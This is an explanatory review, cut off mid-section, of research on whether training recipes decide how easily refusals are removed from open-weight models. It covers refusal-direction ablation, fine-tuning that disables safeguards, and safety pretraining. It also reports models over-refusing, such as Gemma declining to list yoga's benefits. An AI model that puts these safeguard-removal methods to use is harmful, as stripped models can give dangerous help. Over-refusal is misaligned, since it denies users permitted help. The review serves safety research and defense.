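# Does the training recipe decide how hard refusals are to remove from open-weight models?

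## What is refusal training, and what does removing refusals test?

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the parameters that determine how it generates text, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions for making explosives. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo that training. The same attempt works on some models and largely fails on others. This difference may come from the training recipe, meaning all the choices the developer made in building the model, including the pretraining data, the safety data, and the training objectives and their order. The removal method and the way the difference is measured can also produce it.

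### Open weights

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most of the leading models people call open source come without the training data or the training pipeline. A few developers do publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the release. Outsiders can therefore read the full recipe for Olmo 3, but not for Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

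Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse and send a fix to every user at once, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machine. Any protection the copy still has is in its weights, and much of it comes from refusal training.

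That protection is fragile. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned (trained a little further on new examples) specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Open-weight models are also capable, and in late 2025 they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Access to the weights also helps researchers who study refusal, because some of their work requires reading a model's internal numbers, which the interfaces to closed models do not expose.

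### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on about six trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. A base model also reproduces whatever patterns are in its data, including toxic ones. Base models still refuse some harmful requests.

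Most refusal comes from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For safety, the examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and benign prompts with helpful replies. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{benign } x} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

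Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. This loss is about 0.7 for a refusal with probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Training reduces the loss, which makes refusals more likely on prompts where the example response is a refusal. The number α is between 0 and 1, and a larger α puts more weight on refusing harmful prompts but may make the model less useful on ordinary ones.

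Safety examples are usually a small part of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues list about 90,000 safety prompts among 2.27 million (4%) for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Preference optimisation often follows. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and the model learns to favour the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model's parameters directly from these comparisons, and ORPO is a related method. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. It reports that refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, because the model assigned them low probability and training forced it towards them. Refusals that the model had generated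 itself taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects.

About 12,000 of Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 preference prompts concern safety. The preferred answers come from a large Qwen model and the rejected answers from a very small one. These pairs teach Olmo to answer like the stronger model, which may or may not mean refusing a harmful prompt. Two developers who both report "SFT, then DPO" can therefore have trained their models to behave quite differently.

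The last common stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the scores come from a reward model, a second network that has learned from thousands of ranked comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. A typical objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

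where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference copy. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Some developers leave the penalty out, the Olmo team among them.

Reinforcement learning can change how a model handles harmful requests even when safety is not a listed subject of the training prompts. For Olmo 3 Think, those prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Yet the 32-billion-parameter version's score on its developers' safety evaluation rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 after a much longer run on the same data.

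Together, the training stages have a large effect on behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues had an automated judge label the answers of Olmo 3 checkpoints to the harmful requests in a public benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished Instruct model, which answers without written-out reasoning, 3.9%, though the rate did not fall steadily from stage to stage. The way a model arrives at its refusals also seems to vary with the training method, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem report in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). Studying this requires looking at the numbers inside the model, because a refusal rate does not measure it.

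### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and each layer of the model then adds its output to those numbers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In real models it has thousands of entries, and you can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Suppose a model used only two. At some layer, two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), whose average is (5, 4). Two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), whose average is (2, 0). The refusal direction is the first average minus the second:

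$$(5, 4) - (2, 0) = (3, 4)$$

It is an arrow that points from where harmless prompts tend to land towards where harmful ones do. Along the arrow, the harmful prompts are at 6.4 and 6.0 and the harmless ones are at 1.4 and 1.0. At right angles to it, the harmful pair and the harmless pair have the same positions. In this toy model, unlike in real activations, the arrow therefore captures everything that separates the two pairs.

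Subtracting the average activations does not show that refusals depend on the resulting "refusal direction". Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in vocabulary, topic and tone, and any of these could separate the averages. To test whether refusals depend on the direction, researchers need to intervene. Direction ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then answers requests it used to refuse, its refusals depended on that part.

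*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment on 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal by fine-tuning on examples (Qwen and Yi), and others had used preference optimisation (Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3). Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Cancelling a single direction in each model lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers.

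The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, adding the direction to the activations for harmless prompts, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Damage to a model could explain why it stops refusing, but it is a less plausible explanation for refusals that appear when the direction is added.

Arditi and colleagues described their work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of the best way to find such a direction. They also acknowledged that it was unclear what the direction represented, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The finding still shaped most of the research that followed, and for a time the usual summary was that refusal is one direction. Later papers, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*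 (2026), have qualified that summary.

### Refusal drop and remaining refusal

Experiments like this have two outcome measures. Remaining refusal is the share of harmful prompts that the model still refuses after the intervention. Refusal drop is the refusal rate before the intervention minus the rate after it. Both depend on a judge, the model or rule that labels each answer as a refusal or not.

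In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report figures that show why one needs both. They compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning on the public Tulu 3 data, and Meta's Instruct model, which went through all of Meta's post-training. They also made two smaller comparisons in other model families. They cancelled each model's own refusal direction and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts.

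| Model | Refusal before | Remaining refusal | Refusal drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 21% | 17% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 SFT | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 97 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 98% | 0% | 98 |

A small drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that a model is resistant. The base model has the smallest drop of the five, but it had very little refusal to lose, and a change of four prompts in a hundred could easily be chance. Remaining refusal can mislead in the opposite direction, since a low figure may mean that the intervention worked or that the model hardly refused to begin with. The comparison is clean only between models that start from about the same level, as the Tulu and Instruct models do. Both refused nearly everything at first, and after the same kind of intervention one still refused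 79% of the prompts and the other 1%.

The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference between them arose in post-training. Du and colleagues suggest that the preference-optimisation stage in Meta's model may have weakened an internal tendency to refuse that the SFT model kept. They did not test this, and their comparison could not have isolated the effect of that stage, because the models also differ in their fine-tuning data and in who made them.

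The method is a second possible explanation. In the Instruct model, cancelling its own refusal direction left 1% of refusals. Cancelling the direction measured in the Tulu model left 36%, and cancelling the one measured in the base model left 95%. The same weights can therefore lose nearly all their refusals or very few, depending on which direction is cancelled. The search for a direction in the Tulu model may have found a poor one, in which case that model's 79% reflects the search rather than how hard its refusals are to remove.

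There are also causes that belong to neither. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. After an intervention equivalent to direction ablation, Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt in place and to 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B the two figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. An experimenter who kept the default prompts would have concluded that Llama-2 was far more resistant than Qwen, and one who dropped them would have found the two about equal. (Why Llama-2 is so sensitive to its system prompt may itself go back to training. The wording of the prompt did not seem to explain it fully.)

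The judge is another such cause. Du and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared at its beginning. This rule misses refusals that are worded unusually and counts gibberish as compliance. Arditi and colleagues also used a phrase list, but added a separate model to check whether the answers were harmful.

When a method removes refusals from model A but not from model B, the cause could be how the two models were trained, the method itself, or something else. The cause matters to anyone who publishes weights. If the training recipe is responsible, developers can look for recipes whose refusals last, and can build safeguards that shape or read activations with some confidence in the trained model underneath. But model B's resistance may last only until somebody tries a different method if the first method is what failed.

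## What would show that resistance comes from the training recipe?

To separate the effect of the recipe from that of the removal method, researchers have to vary both, in what statisticians call a crossed, or factorial, design. They would train several models that differ only in their recipe, apply several removal methods to each one, and count refusals with the same prompts, system prompt and judge every time. They would also need to fit each method to each model, since a poorly fitted method can make a model look resistant, as may have happened with the Tulu model. Testing many models with one method isn't enough, because the models might rank differently under another method.

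### Recipe effects, method effects and interactions

The figures in this table are invented. They give the remaining refusal for two recipes under two removal methods.

| Invented figures | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10% | 15% |
| Recipe B | 60% | 65% |

With either method, recipe B leaves 50 points more refusal than recipe A. This is a recipe effect, a difference between recipes when the method stays the same. Method 2 also leaves 5 points more refusal than method 1 under both recipes, which is a small method effect.

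Now suppose that recipe B had held up only against method 1.

| Invented figures | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10% | 15% |
| Recipe B | 60% | 12% |

The gap between the recipes is still 50 points under method 1, but under method 2 it has disappeared, and recipe B is even slightly behind. When the size of the recipe effect depends on the method, the two interact. The usual measure of an interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

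$$(B_2 - A_2) - (B_1 - A_1)$$

The original figures give (65 − 15) − (60 − 10) = 0, and the changed figures give (12 − 15) − (60 − 10) = −53.

For a claim about resistance, the lowest figure in a recipe's row matters more than the average, because someone who has the weights can try both methods and keep whichever works better. In the changed table, recipe B leaves an average of 36% of refusals and recipe A leaves 12.5%, a difference of 23.5 points. But under the method that works best against each recipe, B leaves 12% and A leaves 10%, so the developer who chose recipe B has gained almost nothing against that person. Even a row whose lowest figure is 60% supports the claim only for the methods that somebody has tried.

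An interaction of 53 points is obvious, but whether a small one appears can depend on the units. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology. Two influences on the strength of a memory may add up, yet appear to interact when an experimenter measures the probability of recall, because recall does not rise in a straight line with strength. Refusal rates may behave in the same way, since they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The same intervention might lower one model's refusal rate from 50% to 30% but another's only from 5% to 2%.

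One remedy is to repeat the calculation in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes with such limits, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. In the original table, the gap between the recipes in log-odds is 2.60 under method 1 and 2.35 under method 2. The interaction is no longer exactly zero, but the recipe effect is still large under both methods. In the changed table, the gaps are 2.60 and −0.26, so the interaction remains.

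Method 2 leaves more refusal than method 1 in recipe A and less in recipe B. This reversal would remain on any scale that keeps the figures in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states the general rule that rescaling can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph do not cross. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. A reversal that rests on a few prompts could still be due to chance.

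### Why the starting level matters

When models have different refusal rates before an intervention, their ranking by resistance can depend on the measure used. Suppose two hypothetical models, X and Y, both refuse 40% of harmful prompts after the same intervention.

| Invented figures | Refusal before | Remaining refusal | Refusal drop (points) | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 40% | 55 | 42% |
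| Model Y | 45% | 40% | 5 | 89% |

The models are equal when measured by remaining refusal, but Y looks far more resistant when measured by the drop or the share kept. Y's advantage might be real, or it might come from which prompts each model refused at the start. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and Y refused only the 45 most blatant, while X refused those and 50 milder ones. The intervention may have removed all of X's refusals to the milder prompts and left 40 of its 45 refusals to the blatant ones. Each model would then have kept 89% of its refusals on the prompts that both refused at the start, and there would be no difference in resistance to explain. Researchers can check for this by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

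The problem also arises in the results from Du and colleagues, where the Llama base model kept 81% of its refusals and the Tulu model kept 80%. Measured by the share of refusals kept, the Llama model, which rarely refuses, is about as resistant as the Tulu model, which still refuses most harmful requests.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare patients before and after treatment. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. For refusals, this would mean that models with high starting rates tend to show large drops. This is partly arithmetic, because the drop is the starting rate minus the final rate. If the two rates were unrelated but equally spread across a set of models, the correlation between the starting rate and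 the drop would still be about 0.71. Ranking models by their drop in refusals therefore partly ranks them by how often they refused to begin with.

In a clinical trial the standard remedy is to compare final scores while adjusting for the starting scores. Applied to refusals, the calculation would fit an equation such as

$$\text{remaining refusal} = a + b \times \text{refusal before} + c \times \text{recipe}$$

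where recipe is 0 for recipe A and 1 for recipe B. The number *c* estimates how far apart the recipes would be if their models had started from the same level. *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* recommends adjusting in this way even when the groups in a trial look well balanced at the start.

The remedy is less suited to language models than to clinical trials. Trial researchers measure patients before treatment, so the treatment cannot have affected the starting scores. But a training recipe does affect the starting refusal rate, so adjusting for that rate may remove part of the recipe's effect. *Response Time Dynamics From Noncognitive Ordinal Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of depression in older people, warns that outside randomised trials the adjustment can give biased estimates when the starting level is related to the treatment's effect. It also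 calls percentage changes difficult to interpret and uses the plain difference instead. No adjustment fully replaces a comparison between models that start at about the same refusal rate.

### Why released models cannot settle the cause

The easiest way to look for a recipe effect is to test models that developers have already released. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, July 2026) surveyed 24 open-weight models and found that the type of safety training and the architecture predicted loss of refusals better than size did. This fits the idea that recipes matter, but the type of safety training could predict the loss without causing it.

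The survey sorts the models under eight training labels, and seven of these belong to a single developer each. No developer appears under two labels. Comparing labels therefore also means comparing companies, and each company chose its own architecture, pretraining data, model sizes and refusal examples. Any of these could produce the pattern. Separating their effects would require at least some developers who had used two kinds of safety training on otherwise similar models. One of the eight labels is "undisclosed", which doesn't describe a recipe. Hadetskyi and colleagues also used only one removal technique, so they cannot tell whether the recipe has a general effect or one that depends on that technique.

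A larger sample alone would not solve this. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models and tried to predict their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Compared with using only model size and the amount of training data, adding design features such as the share of code in the pretraining data reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. They still cautioned that existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions" and that causal claims need experiments. Released models may also be unrepresentative, because developers are more likely to publish a model that turned out well.

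Liu and colleagues then ran small experiments, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data. The results largely matched what the survey of released models had suggested, although one measure of truthfulness did not follow the expected pattern. None of this work concerned refusals, but it suggests that the July 2026 survey could be a useful source of hypotheses about which training choices to test.

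Missing information also makes the comparison harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The questions include whether a company describes every training stage and its objective, and whether outsiders could replicate the training data from the description. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had made many of the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged, so the fall does not measure a change in disclosure alone. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

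Companies that publish weights differ widely in their transparency scores. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's summary page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Fuller disclosure would tell researchers how two companies' recipes differ, but not which of the many differences made one model's refusals harder to remove.

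### Matched pairs

The alternative is to train new models in matched pairs, where the two models differ in only one training choice. Any difference in their resistance then comes from that choice or from chance.

Two runs of one training recipe can produce different models because training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) therefore separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. For *The MultiBERTs*, they pretrained BERT, an early language model, 25 times, changing only these random elements, so that others could check whether a finding about BERT held beyond a single copy. A claim about a training recipe also needs to be checked across several runs.

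Sellam and colleagues call a comparison paired when both versions of a model start from the same pretrained checkpoint. An invented example shows why this helps. From one pretraining run, recipe A ends with 20% remaining refusal and recipe B with 30%. From another run, recipe A ends with 50% and recipe B with 60%. The runs differ by 30 points, yet recipe B is 10 points ahead in both. A researcher who had only the 50% model from recipe A and the 30% model from recipe B would conclude, wrongly, that recipe A was the more resistant. With *n* pretraining runs, the paired estimate of the recipe effect is the average gap within pairs,

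$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(B_s - A_s\right)$$

where *A<sub>s</sub>* and *B<sub>s</sub>* are the remaining refusal rates of the two models that started from run *s*.

This design suits changes to post-training, and outsiders can use it by giving copies of a published base model two different kinds of safety training. Comparing the checkpoints that developers release after successive training stages is a weaker substitute. For example, Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint is its SFT checkpoint with further training, so a difference between them could reflect the amount of training as well as its type. Changes to pretraining, such as adding safety data, require separate runs from the start. Because those runs don't share a checkpoint, they can differ in other ways too, and researchers need more of them to be equally sure of the result.

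OpenAI has built a matched pair to compare two kinds of safety training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses on the answer, and allows general or partial help where full details would be dangerous. During reinforcement learning the model receives the reward

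$$r = h \times s$$

where *s* measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and *h* how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it may be. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives earns more.

The paired models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and the same data for the rest of post-training. The team also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two released OpenAI models also differ in architecture, data and overall capability.

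On clearly malicious requests, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 10 percentage points more often than o3, but the models in the matched pair were about equally safe. Someone who had compared only these two released models might have credited safe-completion training with the whole gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the approach especially well. That may be right, but the released models differ in too many ways to show it. On ambiguous requests, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion model in the matched pair was safer than its partner.

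Even these two models differ in more than one part of the recipe, because the safe-completion model learned from different example answers as well as from a different reward. Yuan and colleagues measured how safe and helpful the answers were, and how harmful the unsafe ones were, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, but they did not test removal. A study of resistance would have to apply several removal methods to both models and account for different starting levels. A safe-completion model may give limited, harmless help where the other model refuses outright, so its refusal rate could start lower even if its answers are just as safe. Counting unsafe answers before and after each intervention would therefore be a fairer test than counting refusals.

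## Does safety data in pretraining make refusals harder to remove?

OpenAI's matched models had the same pretraining and differed only in post-training. Developers can also change pretraining so that a model learns from text about harm and refusal before it becomes an assistant. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training suppresses unsafe behaviour without erasing what a model learned from unsafe text, so the behaviour can come back. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of safety data and released them, so other researchers can test what each part of the mixture contributes.

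### The ingredients

Maini and colleagues first filtered web documents for harm, scoring each from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They used two classifiers and kept the higher score, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. The filtered corpus contains only documents that scored 0.

Removing everything else would also remove useful knowledge, such as the history of atrocities. A language model therefore rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The rewritten corpus has about 100 billion tokens.

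The team turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. It then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about why such requests are wrong.

The last ingredient is a harmfulness tag, a marker that the team inserted at random points only in unsafe text. A model trained this way learns to predict the marker near harmful content. A decoding method called SafeBeam generates several continuations at once and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave SafeBeam out.

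### Results after ordinary fine-tuning

All the models then went through post-training that included refusal examples, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared only after Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, the kind of harmless data that can accidentally weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with after fine-tuning |
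|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone didn't help, and may have made things slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no unsafe text in its training data never learns how to respond to it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that a filtered model can work out harmful answers from the ordinary facts left in its data. They tested this on small models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that named a drug as a way to cause a given harmful effect, but kept ordinary statements about side effects, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". After harmless fine-tuning, the models still answered 43.2% of requests for a drug that would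 cause harm, apparently by working backwards from these statements. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the figure close to zero, but also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

Harmfulness tags lowered Maini and colleagues' figure to about 8%. Adding tags only during post-training left it at about 30%, which suggests that pretraining mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the models with tags in pretraining also had some tagged examples in their post-training data. Li and colleagues add that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

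### Direction ablation on six variants

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals as a side effect. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, October 2025) tested an intervention that targets refusals directly. The study applied one form of direction ablation to six of the released variants and to four other open-weight models. Each model answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the intervention, and ChatGPT-5 labelled every answer as a refusal or not.

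| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after the intervention |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safest text only | Fell |
| Safest text and rewritten text | Fell on many prompts, from the highest starting level of the six |
| The same, with tags | Stayed high, with a small drop |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | Fell less than without the dialogues |
| The same, with tags and refusal dialogues | Stayed high, with the smallest drop |

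The models in the bottom four rows were all trained on filtered and rewritten text, with tags, refusal dialogues, both or neither added. Either addition helped to preserve refusals, and adding both preserved them best. The model with neither had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the intervention, so a high initial rate did not predict how many refusals would survive. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed rare throughout, so the resistant models were not just refusing everything.

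Agnihotri and colleagues think that a mixture of ingredients spreads safety cues across many features of the activations, leaving less of the safety signal in any one direction. They did not measure this spread, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) proposes a related mechanism for refusals that all begin with the same words. Agnihotri and colleagues also conclude that "refusal-only" training is easy to neutralise, but none of their six variants had refusal dialogues as its only safety ingredient. Their evidence that a single ingredient is weak comes from filtering alone and from filtering with rewriting.

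### How strong is the result?

Fifty prompts are not many. For a refusal rate near one half, the 95% margin of sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points in either direction. Using the same prompts before and after the intervention makes the drop more precise than two separate samples would, but only somewhat. Suppose one variant loses 10 of its 50 refusals and another loses 5, with no new refusals in either. The drops are 20 and 10 points, and the margin on the 10-point gap between them is still about 14 points if the errors are independent. A collapse in one variant and almost no change in another would be hard to put down to chance. The order of the three variants that held up better is much less certain.

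Agnihotri and colleagues report no error bars and give "Too expensive" as the reason. That reason applies to measuring variation between training runs, but not to sampling error, which anyone can calculate from the counts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a study of models of the same size, reports that each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 high-end processors. The ablation study has one model per variant, and the developers' model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a single random seed. A second run of the same recipe might give a different result, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that pretraining runs of one recipe can refuse different prompts.

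The full combination's published name also indicates that it was fine-tuned on a later version of the data than the other five variants, so some of its resistance could come from that data. The variants that added only tags or only refusal dialogues have the same version label as the weaker ones, so they provide a cleaner comparison, although their advantage was smaller.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled the answers of all 20 systems (ten models, before and after) to 10 of the prompts. They agreed on 195 of the 200 answers and then settled the other five. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated at about 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.75 for a rule that looks for stock phrases. That rule tended to count a disclaimer as a refusal even when a full answer followed. However, a correlation between counts can hide errors that cancel out, and ten prompts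 cover few kinds of request.

As with safe-completion models, refusal counts here don't measure how harmful the answers are. The judge is instructed to count even a partial attempt to fulfil a request as a non-refusal, and a model trained on cautionary text may answer a harmful prompt with a harmless explanation of the dangers. Some of the variants counted as having lost their refusals may therefore be no more dangerous than before.

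### Why did Qwen3 keep its refusals?

Results varied among the other open-weight models. Refusals fell sharply in SmolLM2, which has the same architecture and size as the six variants, and in Llama-3.3-70B, which had the largest drop among the bigger models. GLM-4-9B lost some refusals, and Qwen3-14B lost none. Agnihotri and colleagues don't explain the Qwen3-14B result, which was surprising because earlier work they cite had found its predecessor, Qwen2.5, highly susceptible.

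Alibaba may have changed its safety training between the two generations in a way that made refusals harder to remove. Size is a less likely reason, at least by itself, since the Llama model has five times as many parameters as Qwen3 and lost far more of its refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues also applied the same procedure to every model, and it may not have suited Qwen3 or the Tulu model.

Some evidence suggests that a uniform procedure can fail in this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* looked for one measurement setting that would work across twelve closely related models. The best candidate passed the checks in only 5 of the 12, and in 14 of 72 other models. But when the researchers fitted the measurement to each of the twelve separately, ablation doubled every model's vulnerability to plain harmful requests. If one setting doesn't work across such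 similar models, Qwen3's result is weak evidence that its refusals are hard to remove. The same doubt applies less strongly to the full combination of safety ingredients, because the six variants have the same architecture.

### Does it matter when the safety data comes?

A more tightly controlled experiment suggests that safety text in pretraining can protect refusals, but only under certain conditions. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained Olmo 2 model with a billion parameters and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and then the same DPO on general preference data.

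After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, so their later drops can be compared directly. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. These are averages over three random seeds for the later training, and the 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9. The safety copy also lost less under reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, dropping 6.1 points compared with 16.9 for the web copy.

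The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Text about norms and AI policy contained more explicit refusal wording but gave no consistent protection, so the protection does not seem to come from copying refusal phrases. The average loss on three tests also depended on the order of the training text. It was about 21 points when the safety text came after a block of filtered web text, and about 36 when the same two blocks were reversed.

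When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining, the benefit shrank from 9.1 points in a model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after four trillion. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need far more safety text to get a similar effect. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and scores from a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

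*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested the kinds of safety data used by Maini and colleagues, introducing them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. With ordinary decoding, the 20% start gave the best protection after fine-tuning on mathematics. This does not contradict the finding that safety text should come last, because the experiment varied when the safety data began. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from amount.

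Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart in the models' activations. This could help a safeguard that monitors activations, but it does not show that refusals are harder to remove. Clearer separation might even make a refusal direction easier to find, and the study did not test direction ablation.

### Deliberate fine-tuning

The training in these timing experiments was harmless and removed refusals only as a side effect. People who want to remove refusals can instead fine-tune on harmful examples. When Li and colleagues did this to SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, its rate of unsafe answers rose above 75%. Even with SafeBeam, the rate stayed above 60%. Safety pretraining may therefore protect refusals against some interventions but do little against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

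Li and colleagues also tested their own pretraining method, which inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each stretch of pretraining text so that the model learns to check its own output as it writes. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers 7% of the time when the developer controlled both how users fine-tuned it and how it generated text, and 79.5% of the time when users controlled both, as they do with an open-weight model. When users controlled both, even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to about 21%.

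## Do different training methods build refusal differently inside the model?

Developers who leave pretraining alone can still choose how to teach refusal afterwards. The July 2026 survey of released models found that the type of safety training predicted how many refusals a model lost, but nearly every type was used by only one company. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. In September 2026, they reported on nine models, produced by applying each of three training methods to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They compared how well the models refused and how refusal worked inside them.

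### The three methods

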